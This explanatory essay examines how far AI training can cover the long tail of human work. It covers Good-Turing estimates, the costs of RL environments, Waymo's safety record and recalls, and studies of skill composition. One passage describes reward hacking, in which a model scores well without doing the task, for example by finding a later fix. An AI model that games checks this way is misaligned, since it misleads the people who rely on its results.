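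Independence is a strong assumption. Common tasks probably cluster in common jobs, so a model that can do one part of a call-centre job can probably do the others. If the clustering were perfect, covering 84 per cent of tasks would mean covering 84 per cent of jobs completely. The true share of jobs covered completely is somewhere between 3 and 84 per cent, a range wide enough that people who agree about tasks can disagree greatly about jobs. An employer may also accept a model that does only part of a job. If tasks are independent, the model can do about 17 of the 20 tasks on average, and a person does the other three.

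### Estimating the share not yet seen

A developer can estimate how much is missing with a method that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Suppose a firm logs 10,000 requests, chosen at random from everything its staff ask for, and sorts them into types. If 1,600 of the requests are the only ones of their type, the Good-Turing estimate is that the next request has a 1,600/10,000, or 16 per cent, chance of being a type that isn't in the log.

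To see why this works, pick a logged request at random and imagine that it arrived last. It would have been new on arrival only if no other request in the log shared its type, which is true of 1,600 of the 10,000 requests.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same estimate in its analysis of arbitrary facts, and gives a guarantee due to McAllester and Ortiz. If M is the true chance that the next item is new, GT is the estimate and N is the number of items logged, then with probability at least 1 − γ:

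|M − GT| ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √( ln(4/γ) / N )

For 10,000 requests and 95 per cent confidence (γ = 0.05), the margin is about 5 percentage points, so the firm can say that between 11 and 21 per cent of its work is missing from the log. For the job with 20 independent tasks, this puts the chance of complete coverage between 1 and 10 per cent. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take a million requests. The margin is a worst-case guarantee, and the estimate will usually be closer.

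Good-Turing measures how often something new will turn up, but the number of new kinds of task matters more to a developer with a budget. In the illustration above, 900,000 of the million tasks make up only the last 16 per cent of occurrences. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version of the method to estimate how many theorems a language model knows beyond those it has already produced. Items that appear only once or twice indicate a much larger set of equally rare items that haven't appeared at all.

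Both methods require someone to decide when two requests are of the same type, which brings back the problem of how finely to divide work. Anthropic found that almost every O*NET task in its February sample had already appeared in an earlier one. But the O*NET list is fixed and coarse, so even a request that no model has seen before is assigned to an existing task. The overlap therefore doesn't show that Claude's users have nearly run out of new tasks.

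### How developers produce coverage

The most direct way to cover a task is to have an expert demonstrate it and train the model to imitate the steps. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI's Project Mercury paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose.

RL environments take more work. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI in early 2026, gathered accounts from 18 people at AI companies and the start-ups that supply them. One of their examples is a copy of Airbnb's website in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Each practice task in an environment has its own instruction and grader. One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, but a coding environment often supports just one.

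Much professional work has no single right answer to check. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025), in *Sweatshop data is over*, argue that no simple scoring script can tell whether a model would make an effective lawyer, and that what experts know but have never written down now limits progress. AI companies therefore pay the experts to write rubrics. According to Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, they hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals through firms such as Surge and Mercor to design tasks, write model answers and specify what earns a reward. (This is again Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, not the podcast host.)

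The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. In a coding exercise, for example, it may look up the fix in a later version of the program. Closing these loopholes takes many rounds of testing.

Tasks also have to be the right difficulty for the model. A common training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces what the better ones did, so the model learns nothing if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one said a developer might discard a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. Each task is therefore useful for only part of a model's training, so a developer needs easier and harder versions of the same work.

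### What it costs

Barber and Denain, together with Kourabi and Patel, give a fair idea of prices at the start of 2026:

| Item | Usual price |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One practice task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| The same item sold to one customer only | 4 to 5 times as much |

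Practice also uses a lot of computing. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the cost for a single task. If the model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, the computing for that task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize uses this figure to argue that customers should buy more expensive environments, since a bad task wastes the computing spent on it. Mechanize sells environments, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but anyone can redo the calculation with different inputs.

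These prices make it possible to put a rough cost on the long tail. Assume that a practice task costs $1,000 to build and $2,400 to run, and that a model needs 100 of them for each real task. The 100 is invented. Then:

| Tasks covered, out of a million | Share of occurrences | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 68% | $3.4 billion |
| 100,000 | 84% | $34 billion |
| 866,000 | 99% | $294 billion |

The first 68 percentage points of coverage cost $50 million each, and the last 15 cost about $17 billion each. Even so, $294 billion is only about 1.5 per cent of what the world's knowledge workers are paid in a year, assuming that total is $20 trillion. On these assumptions, covering nearly all tasks would be cheap if the tasks stayed the same and developers could turn all of them into practice tasks.

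But this conclusion depends on the invented figure of 100 practice tasks for each real one. If a model needed 10,000, 99 per cent coverage would cost $29 trillion. Poor learning efficiency, or poor transfer from practice to real tasks, could therefore make the plan unaffordable without making it impossible in principle.

Actual spending is nearer the top of the table than the bottom. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. At $1,000 each, that would buy a million practice tasks. It is still small compared with spending on computing, which projections put at around $19 billion for OpenAI's research in 2026. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees, and believe that Surge, the larger supplier of experts, has annualised revenue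 close to $1 billion. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which at $20,000 each would cost several million dollars.

Money evidently isn't what limits the suppliers. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but hard to manage and check as their numbers grow. For instance, contractors may secretly use a language model to write the training material.

In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who sees this as a return to the expert systems of earlier decades, when companies paid specialists to write down their reasoning as rules for a program. Now they pay specialists for examples. Millidge concludes that the models still lack the core of learning that an AGI would need. The comparison fits the labour, but a hand-written rule applied only to the cases its author had described, while training on an example can also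 improve a model's work on other cases.

### Ten thousand years of practice

One can also measure coverage in time. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimate that RL at the scale they envision needs about 10,000 years of practice tasks, counted by how long a person would take to do them. They too write for Mechanize, so they are estimating demand that their own company hopes to meet.

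Their estimate starts from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes a problem, a person working day and night would need about six years to do them all. Reinforcement learning (RL) on those problems used about 6 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. Using as much computing for RL as companies now use for the initial training on text would take about 6 × 10^26, a thousand times more. If the computing per problem stays the same, the model needs a thousand times as much practice material, or about 6,000 years of human work, which they round up to 10,000.

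The figure is therefore an estimate of how much material a developer needs to use a very large computing budget without repeating the same tasks more often than DeepSeek did, not of how much practice would cover all human work. Barnett and colleagues expect that this much varied practice would make models able to adapt to new tasks from a few examples, but the calculation is not evidence for or against that prediction.

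Ten thousand years is about 88 million hours, or 12.5 million tasks of seven hours each, the average task length in GDPval. At $1,000 each, these tasks would cost $12.5 billion. That is more than anyone is known to spend on environments, but less than OpenAI is projected to spend on computing for research this year.

Recording people at work could supply material much faster. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, four months would yield about 300 years of experience per job. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 670,000 hours per job, so recordings from about 130 jobs would match Mechanize's 10,000 years.

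The comparison overstates the value of the recordings. Each one shows a single attempt at the work, with no grader and no way for the model to go back to the middle and try something else. The 670,000 hours also contain only about 95,000 seven-hour tasks, whereas Forethought's imagined sceptic thinks that today's methods need millions of worked examples for every job. Forethought doesn't dispute this about today's methods. Its calculation assumes that AI systems have already invented learning methods at least as efficient as a person's. Three hundred years of experience would be ample for a learner like that, but coverage would then no longer be a substitute for efficient learning.

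Firms may also refuse to be recorded. A company's knowledge of its own work often keeps competitors out, and if it gives that knowledge to an AI developer, the developer can sell the resulting skill to everyone. Forethought notes that companies selling AI to businesses currently win customers by promising never to train on their data.

Forethought gives two reasons to think that refusals won't last. The data may be worth far more to the whole economy than to the firm that holds it, so a developer could pay more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in the developer's own shares. Or the firm could have a model trained on its data for its exclusive use. Forethought finds the second reason more convincing, but acknowledges that managers may distrust the developer, employees may resist training their replacements, and some owners may want to keep running their businesses. It expects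 competition to erode this resistance, because once one firm in an industry has automated, the others will have to follow.

The exclusive arrangement gives up the savings from amortisation, though. If each of 5,000 insurers trains a private model on private recordings, each pays the full cost of training a model that learns inefficiently.

### Tasks that nobody can replay

Some tasks are hard to cover whatever the budget. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why models were so slow to learn to use ordinary software through a screen, even though it's easy to check success, such as whether an item was ordered. He blames several things, including a shortage of good visual data, but thinks people underrate the need for a task to be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from exactly the same starting point. A thousand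 copies can each work on an identical copy of a faulty program, but they can't all practise the same purchase on Amazon's real website because Amazon would detect and block them.

Developers get round this by building copies of websites, at the prices given above. But Patel doubts that anyone could do the same for winning a court case, running an election campaign, trading profitably or building a company. These have to be attempted in the real world, and each attempt produces a single result for thousands of decisions, perhaps months or years later. If a start-up fails in its third year, its founder can't return to the first year and change only the price of the product to see whether that was the mistake. A model in a simulator can do this hundreds of times, which is how RL compensates for learning so little from each attempt.

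Laboratory biology lies in between. Experiments can be repeated, but Kourabi and Patel estimate that each one costs hundreds to thousands of dollars, and many take hours or days. At $500 an experiment, 64 attempts at one practice task would cost $32,000, compared with Mechanize's figure of $480 for a task done on a computer. Kourabi and Patel suggest using a rubric to reward the individual steps of an experiment, so that training doesn't have to wait for the final result.

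The same idea would help with Patel's examples. A court case involves research, drafting and questioning witnesses, and a developer can build practice tasks for each, with experienced lawyers as graders. The model then learns to produce work that experienced lawyers approve of. This is very useful because they can usually recognize a good argument, but they sometimes lose cases, so their approval doesn't guarantee that an argument will win in court.

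### Tasks too local to be worth a pipeline

Patel's other example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her recent work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. The AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that."

Patel thought the answer missed the point. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has many other small tasks like this one. He argued that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their job.

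Suppose, again with invented numbers, that she spends two hours a week on the slides and her time costs $50 an hour. Automating the task would save $5,200 a year. At the prices above, a set of 100 practice tasks costs $340,000, which would take 65 years to recover. A simple image classifier needs much less. If it cost $10,000 in all, it would pay for itself in about two years, provided the laboratory didn't change its stain or microscope. The AI researcher was right that the training is easy, but whether it is worth doing depends on how many people share the task, and she might be the only one.

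A defender of coverage can answer that this divides the work too finely. If a supplier collected slides from 500 laboratories, recognising macrophages on any laboratory's slides would become a single common task, and a model trained on that much variety might also work on slides from a 501st. This seems quite likely to work for macrophages. The supplier would probably have more trouble finding data to pool that would teach a model which colleague's estimates to double, or why one customer's invoices go out a day late.

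The market for custom training suggests where the limit currently lies. OpenAI and several start-ups offer to train a model by RL on a customer's own tasks. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI's service is unstable and too expensive for most customers, and that the start-ups charge about a fifth as much and often lose money. Typical jobs, such as operating Salesforce or closing support tickets, are common to many firms.

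Physical work also varies from place to place. Patel points out that people with little training can do useful work with today's robots by remote control, so the hardware can't be the main obstacle. Yet developers go into a thousand different homes to collect data on picking up dishes and folding laundry.

### Letting AI build the simulators

All these costs are based on people building the practice tasks. If models could build them, rare tasks would become cheap to cover, and a separate training process might be worthwhile even for one laboratory's slides.

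This is already happening in programming. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated method called SWE-rebench, which began with 450,000 proposed code changes from public projects. A language model worked out how to install each program, and the system then ran the program's tests. It kept a change only if at least one test failed without the change, every such test passed with it, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5 per cent of the changes. Another method, SWE-smith, uses a model to introduce faults into working programs and keeps the faults that at least one test detects. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, which would have cost about $25 million to commission at $1,000 each.

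Barnett and colleagues want to extend this by having models rebuild existing software from a detailed specification. Grading is simple in principle, because it only requires checking whether the copy behaves like the original, but they concede that writing thorough tests takes a lot of engineering. They also doubt that such practice would teach a model to manage people or projects.

Outside programming, the evidence from 2026 is weaker. One researcher at an AI company complained to Barber and Denain that everyone's approach is to "vibe code a buggy website which isn't useful", meaning that they let a model write the copy without checking it properly. Kourabi and Patel report that a few companies have models write grading rubrics, but that the big AI companies still mostly use material from people. Models can also be too lenient when they do the grading. The Center for AI Safety's automated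 judge passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did. According to Forethought, training only on material written by models often works less well than training on a mixture that includes some human work.

Patel expects models to become good enough at programming to build faithful copies of most applications, and thinks their slow progress in using software may soon speed up. He also describes a more speculative possibility, which he calls dreaming, in which a model would build its own simulator of a particular user's work from what it had seen, and practise there. His precedent is EfficientZero, which plays dozens of simulated games for every step in the real game. It would probably beat a novice after each had spent two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game.

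EfficientZero could check its simulator against the real game at every step, and a copy of a spreadsheet program can be checked against the original. But a model that simulates a jury can draw only on what it has already learned about juries. After ten thousand simulated trials, it would be very good at persuading the simulated jury, which may differ from a real one. This practice could still help, as mock trials help human lawyers, but correcting the simulator takes real verdicts. Those arrive slowly, and the fewer there are, the more it matters how much the model can learn from each one.

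## What does self-driving show about covering one task?

Developers have spent longer trying to cover driving nearly completely than almost any other common task. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has the longest public record. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It took eleven years to cover one task in one city. San Francisco followed in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024.

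### Twenty hours against millions of miles

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, as Patel notes in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He claims that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's first 16 years of seeing and moving as training.

We can partly check this for Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. If the average speed was 20 miles an hour, that is about 13.6 million hours, or 680,000 times the teenager's practice. But a 16-year-old has also been awake for about 88,000 hours, and counting those reduces the ratio to about 150. To reach Patel's figure, we would have to add supervised test drives and simulation. Waymo gives no mileage for simulation on its safety page, saying only that road and simulated driving together come to "hundreds of human lifetimes".

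These ratios are rough for other reasons too. The cars drove those miles after they were already good enough to drive alone, so the total overstates how much road driving they needed to reach that level. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is also still a poor driver. But someone who has driven 300 hours a year for 20 years has 6,000 hours of experience, and Waymo's total is about 2,300 times that. The ratios would have to be wrong by a very large factor for Waymo's system to learn as efficiently as a person. There is no comparable public figure for Tesla, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo reports its driverless mileage voluntarily.

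### The safety record

Despite this inefficiency, the finished system crashes much less often than people do. These are Waymo's latest figures, in crashes per million miles:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

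Waymo did this analysis itself, using a method its researchers had published in a peer-reviewed journal. That paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered the first 56.7 million miles. The crashes come from reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The benchmark uses police records and mileage estimates from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

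People don't report about 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the benchmark would be 2.56 and the reduction 74 per cent. Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction in serious crashes anywhere between roughly 85 and 99 per cent. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a separate result on deaths.

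The IIHS researchers did their own analysis, using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counting only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 of these crashes, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. It had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own result. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

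Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re. The study found 88 per cent fewer property claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was with people driving the newest cars, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference.

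It is harder to tell how much of this safety comes from training coverage. The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a system that is always attentive could beat it even if it handled rare situations no better than a sober person. A crash in January 2026 offers some evidence that attentiveness is not the whole explanation. A Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked to under 6 miles an hour, and that a fully attentive person would have hit the child at about 14 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). But this is a single case, and the comparison comes from Waymo's own model.

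### School buses in Austin

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, cameras on Austin's school buses repeatedly filmed Waymo cars driving past.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the feature made the car drive on.

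The cars had recognised the school bus and were stopping or had stopped, so this fault didn't come from a shortage of school buses in the training data. A sensible rule produced the wrong action because engineers had changed another part of the system. A person who gets better at predicting cyclists doesn't forget to wait for a school bus. To catch such a fault before release, a developer has to test old skills again after every change, so the tests, like the training, need wide coverage. The fault also affected all 3,067 vehicles with the software, because copying a system's skills to every vehicle copies its mistakes too.

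Waymo fixed the problem fairly quickly. It traced the first known case to 22 September, found the cause in October and decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule. Every car had the fix by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case.

But the violations continued. Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, wrote to Waymo that it had recorded 19 since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place. Delays in updating some cars may explain those five, but they can't explain the later violations. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) dates the 20th citation to 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more passes from 11 December to 12 January. The district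 had asked Waymo to stop operating at school travel times, and Waymo refused.

In early December, the district provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and two Waymo cars spent four hours there, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo described the exercise as collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that Waymo suspected its data lacked some examples, in addition to suspecting the faulty interaction.

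The pass on 12 January had another cause, described in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

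FOX 7 Austin reports that about 98 per cent of people cited for illegally passing a stopped school bus don't get a second citation. This doesn't by itself show that people learn more efficiently than Waymo's cars, because a single person may meet very few stopped school buses in a year, while Waymo says its fleet safely handles thousands of encounters a week. All its cars also run the same driving software, so a violation by any of them counts as a repeat. A fair comparison would need violations per encounter for both people and robotaxis.

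The case was still open a year later. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining 2,895 vehicles to see whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If the problem ended then, the repair took about six months instead of eight weeks.

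### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in junctions with their hazard lights on. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended service at 6 p.m. and resumed the next day.

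Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and it says they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm what it should do. Waymo explained in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), another Reuters report, that so many cars sent requests at once that replies were slow, and the waiting cars made the traffic worse. On Waymo's account, the main cause was a limit on remote help.

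Suppose, to use invented numbers, that ten remote workers each need a minute per request. If 200 cars ask at different times over an hour, they rarely wait long. If all 200 ask at the same moment, the last one waits 20 minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction. The number of helpers to employ therefore depends on whether requests arrive together, as well as on how often the system needs help. An estimate of frequency alone, like the earlier ones for a long tail of tasks, isn't enough to decide it.

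Waymo said it had set up these confirmation checks early in its deployment. When the fleet was small, asking a person in doubtful cases took little effort. By the time of the power cut, Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, and they all relied on the same remote workers.

It is unclear how long this repair took. Service returned within a day, but most of the electricity did too, so the cars may not have been fixed by then. Waymo promised to adapt its technology to such events, and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Large disruptions have continued to strand the cars. In July 2026, Waymos idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*).

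A self-driving system can have an excellent crash record and still fail in ways the record doesn't measure. These blockages don't affect the crash rates above unless someone collides with a stopped car. The school bus violations don't affect them either, since Waymo says the recalled fault caused no collisions.

### Making the task smaller

Training coverage is the share of the situations a fleet meets that its training covered. An operator can raise it by training on more of those situations or by keeping the cars away from uncovered ones. For example, if half of the uncovered situations a fleet met occurred in storms, parking the cars during storms would halve the number of them it met, without any learning.

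In May 2026, Waymo recalled its software because cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). On 18 November, it paused service in San Francisco after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, it stopped all service in the city indefinitely ahead of more storms (Barmann, *Monday Morning Headlines*, 2026).

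Waymo classes its cars as Level 4, which means they drive without human intervention but only within set areas or conditions. Level 5 cars, which could drive anywhere in all conditions, don't exist yet. The cities in Waymo's safety data have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash rates nor the human benchmark covers driving in snow. Someone who learned to drive in Phoenix would probably drive badly in their first snowstorm, but might well complete the trip.

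Maps make the task smaller too. Jacobs explains in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that the cars continually compare what their sensors detect with detailed maps loaded in advance. The software therefore starts out knowing things about a street that a visiting driver would have to work out on arrival. In Chollet's terms, these maps are priors. Waymo has to prepare them for each new city, but can reuse them for every later ride there.

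Remote workers then handle some of the unusual situations that remain. This takes few workers when such situations are rare and happen at different times. Waymo's record is therefore the combined result of software, maps, weather rules and people.

### What carries over to other work

Self-driving supports the coverage argument's central claim that a slow learner can beat the average person at a common task, at least within limits that its operator chooses. But driving is easier to cover than much other work. A crash or a traffic citation is clear evidence that something went wrong, and many drivers face the same situations under similar rules. A car also has few possible actions, mainly steering, braking and accelerating. A legal brief or a marketing plan can go wrong in many more ways, and its author may never find out why it failed.

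Mistakes in office work usually do less harm than mistakes in driving. A model that processed 99 of every 100 invoices correctly could be well worth paying for, because someone can correct the last one later, but a car with the same success rate at junctions would be far too dangerous to release. Developers can therefore release an office model at much lower coverage than a driverless car, and Waymo presumably spent some of its eleven years before public launch achieving the extra reliability that driving requires.

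Human help can also go further in an office, where a delayed answer is seldom dangerous. But too many requests could still arrive at once, as they did in San Francisco. If a government changed a tax form overnight, thousands of copies of an accounting model might need help on the same morning, and the few accountants a firm had kept for difficult cases would have a long queue.

Employers can narrow a task as Waymo does. An insurer, for example, can give a model the routine claims and send the others to people. This works only if someone can tell early which claims are routine. Waymo can anticipate bad weather from a forecast, but a fraudulent claim may look ordinary when it arrives. Some employers also can't turn difficult work away. An emergency room can't suspend service during a flood as a robotaxi company can, because it has to treat the injured.

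## Does training on many tasks carry over to the tasks in between?

Tasks share parts, but the earlier cost estimates assumed that a developer must cover each task separately. Someone who writes a memo on fishing quotas has to read regulations, do some arithmetic and explain the result, and may have learned each skill on a different subject. If a model can recombine skills in this way, its training has to cover the skills but not every task that uses them.

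If training on individual skills carried over to combinations of them, it could save a great deal of money. A thousand skills can form 499,500 pairs and about 8.25 trillion sets of five. If each skill or combination needs 100 practice tasks at $3,400 apiece, as before, covering the thousand skills would cost $340 million and covering every pair $170 billion. Covering every set of five would cost about $2.8 quintillion, many thousands of times what the world economy produces in a year. Most of those sets are useless, but if only one in a million were useful, covering just those would still cost $2.8 trillion.

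*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) makes the same point about multi-step tasks, which grow exponentially in number as the number of steps increases. It proposes teaching the model the basic skills separately, then showing it a few examples of how to combine them.

### Combining skills in a piece of text

In 2023, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal offered a theory of why a language model might combine skills that never appeared together in its training text. They treated each piece of text as drawing on several skills, chosen more or less at random from a long list. A model that predicts such text better must make fewer mistakes with combinations of skills. Since there are far more combinations than pieces of text, the model can't have learned each combination separately. Under their assumptions, a model scaled up tenfold can combine twice as many skills equally well.

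In the Skill-Mix test, a model must write a short text on a given topic that shows several randomly chosen skills, such as using a metaphor or committing a particular logical fallacy. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills. The researchers argued that its training text was unlikely to have contained many of those combinations.

Success on Skill-Mix is weak evidence that a model can carry out long chains of work. A paragraph can contain both a metaphor and a fallacy, and a weak metaphor doesn't spoil the fallacy, whereas each step in a calculation depends on the one before. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that linguistic skills often correspond to particular words or instructions, while reasoning skills are harder to define and interact in less obvious ways.

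### How far pattern matching can reach

In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model can perform just by detecting which parts of its input are interchangeable. They published their code under the name "coverage principle".

Suppose a company uses job title and years of service to set an employee's grade, then uses grade and country to set a holiday allowance. A model sees titles, years, countries and allowances, but never the grades. In the training data, a clerk with six years' service and an analyst with two get the same allowance as each other in France and in Spain. The model can infer that the two are interchangeable. If it has also seen the clerk's allowance in Japan, it can work out the analyst's allowance there without having seen it. If nothing in training links the analyst to anyone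 else, it can only guess.

Chang and colleagues use "coverage" to mean everything that a chain of such swaps can reach. This includes cases that never appeared in training, so "reach" may be a clearer word.

The data requirement depends on how many shared contexts (countries, in the example) the model needs before it treats two employees as interchangeable. Call that number k, and suppose there are n titles, n lengths of service, n countries and n grades. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Chang and colleagues prove that getting every new combination of familiar parts right takes about this many training examples:

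N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

The exponent follows from a rough count. There are n² kinds of employee, so N examples show each kind in about m = N/n² countries. Two given kinds share about m²/n countries on average. When that average is below one, the chance that they share k countries is roughly (m²/n)^k. About n kinds have the same grade, so each should have at least one partner once n × (m²/n)^k reaches 1. Solving for m gives n^(0.5 − 0.5/k), and multiplying by n² gives the formula for N.

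With n = 1,000 and k = 2, the formula gives about 5.6 million examples out of a billion possible cases. From those examples, a pure pattern-matcher could fill in the rest of the table, which is over 99 per cent of it.

The saving was smaller in the experiments. Chang and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on randomly filled tables. With 50 values for each input, 5,000 examples brought every test case within reach of a model that needs only one shared context. The trained models needed about 20,000, a third of all the combinations of familiar parts. They learned cases with more shared contexts sooner. On cases out of reach, they did no better than chance no matter how long they trained.

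Making the models 20 times larger didn't change how fast the data requirement grew. The measured exponent was 2.26 for the two-step task, close to the prediction, and 2.58 for a three-step task. The data requirement grew more slowly when training examples also showed the intermediate results, which in the holiday example would be the grades. For three steps, the exponent fell to 1.76, so ten times as many values required about 58 times as much data instead of 380 times.

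Models given nearly every combination still failed under ordinary training when one fact affected the answer both directly and through an intermediate result. Suppose managers also get two extra days' holiday, so that job title affects the allowance both directly and through the grade. Two employees with the same grade are then interchangeable only if they also have the same title. On tasks like this, one model reached 96 per cent only after 36,000 passes through the data. Showing the intermediate results helped but didn't remove the problem. Office work often has this structure, as when a customer's history affects both the price and the wording of the letter that explains it.

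In the long tail of rare tasks, many combinations appear in few contexts, so a model can be unable in practice to do a task even when all of its parts are familiar.

However, the law describes only one way of generalising. Chang and colleagues used random tables so that no other way would work. Real tasks have regularities that a model can exploit, such as sums that are the same in either order, or an operation that recurs at several steps. A language model that has learned such regularities may need much less data than the formula suggests.

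### Whether RL teaches combination

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL can teach a pretrained model to combine skills it already has. They used Llama 3.1 8B and 25 functions that alter a string of letters, such as by putting brackets around each character or removing repeats. The model first learned each function separately from correct worked answers. The researchers then hid the definitions and gave it RL problems that named functions only by meaningless labels such as "func_16". They split the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one, and tested it on combinations from the other.

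After RL on single functions, the model solved about 90 per cent of single-function problems but fewer than 25 per cent of pairs and almost none of the longer chains. RL on pairs raised its score to 64 per cent on new pairs, from 5 to about 30 per cent on triples, and from 1 to 15 per cent on chains of four. Fine-tuning the model on correct solutions to the same pairs, without RL, got it to only 15 per cent on pairs and never above 2.6 per cent on triples.

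Training the model to combine some skills improved its ability to combine others, including in longer chains than it was trained on. Developers need this kind of carry-over if they are to avoid training on trillions of combinations. But accuracy roughly halved with each extra function, and if that continued, the model would solve well under 1 per cent of chains of ten functions.

Later work found similar gains in mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins ordinary problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part ones from 40 to 69 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 per cent for one with 30 billion.

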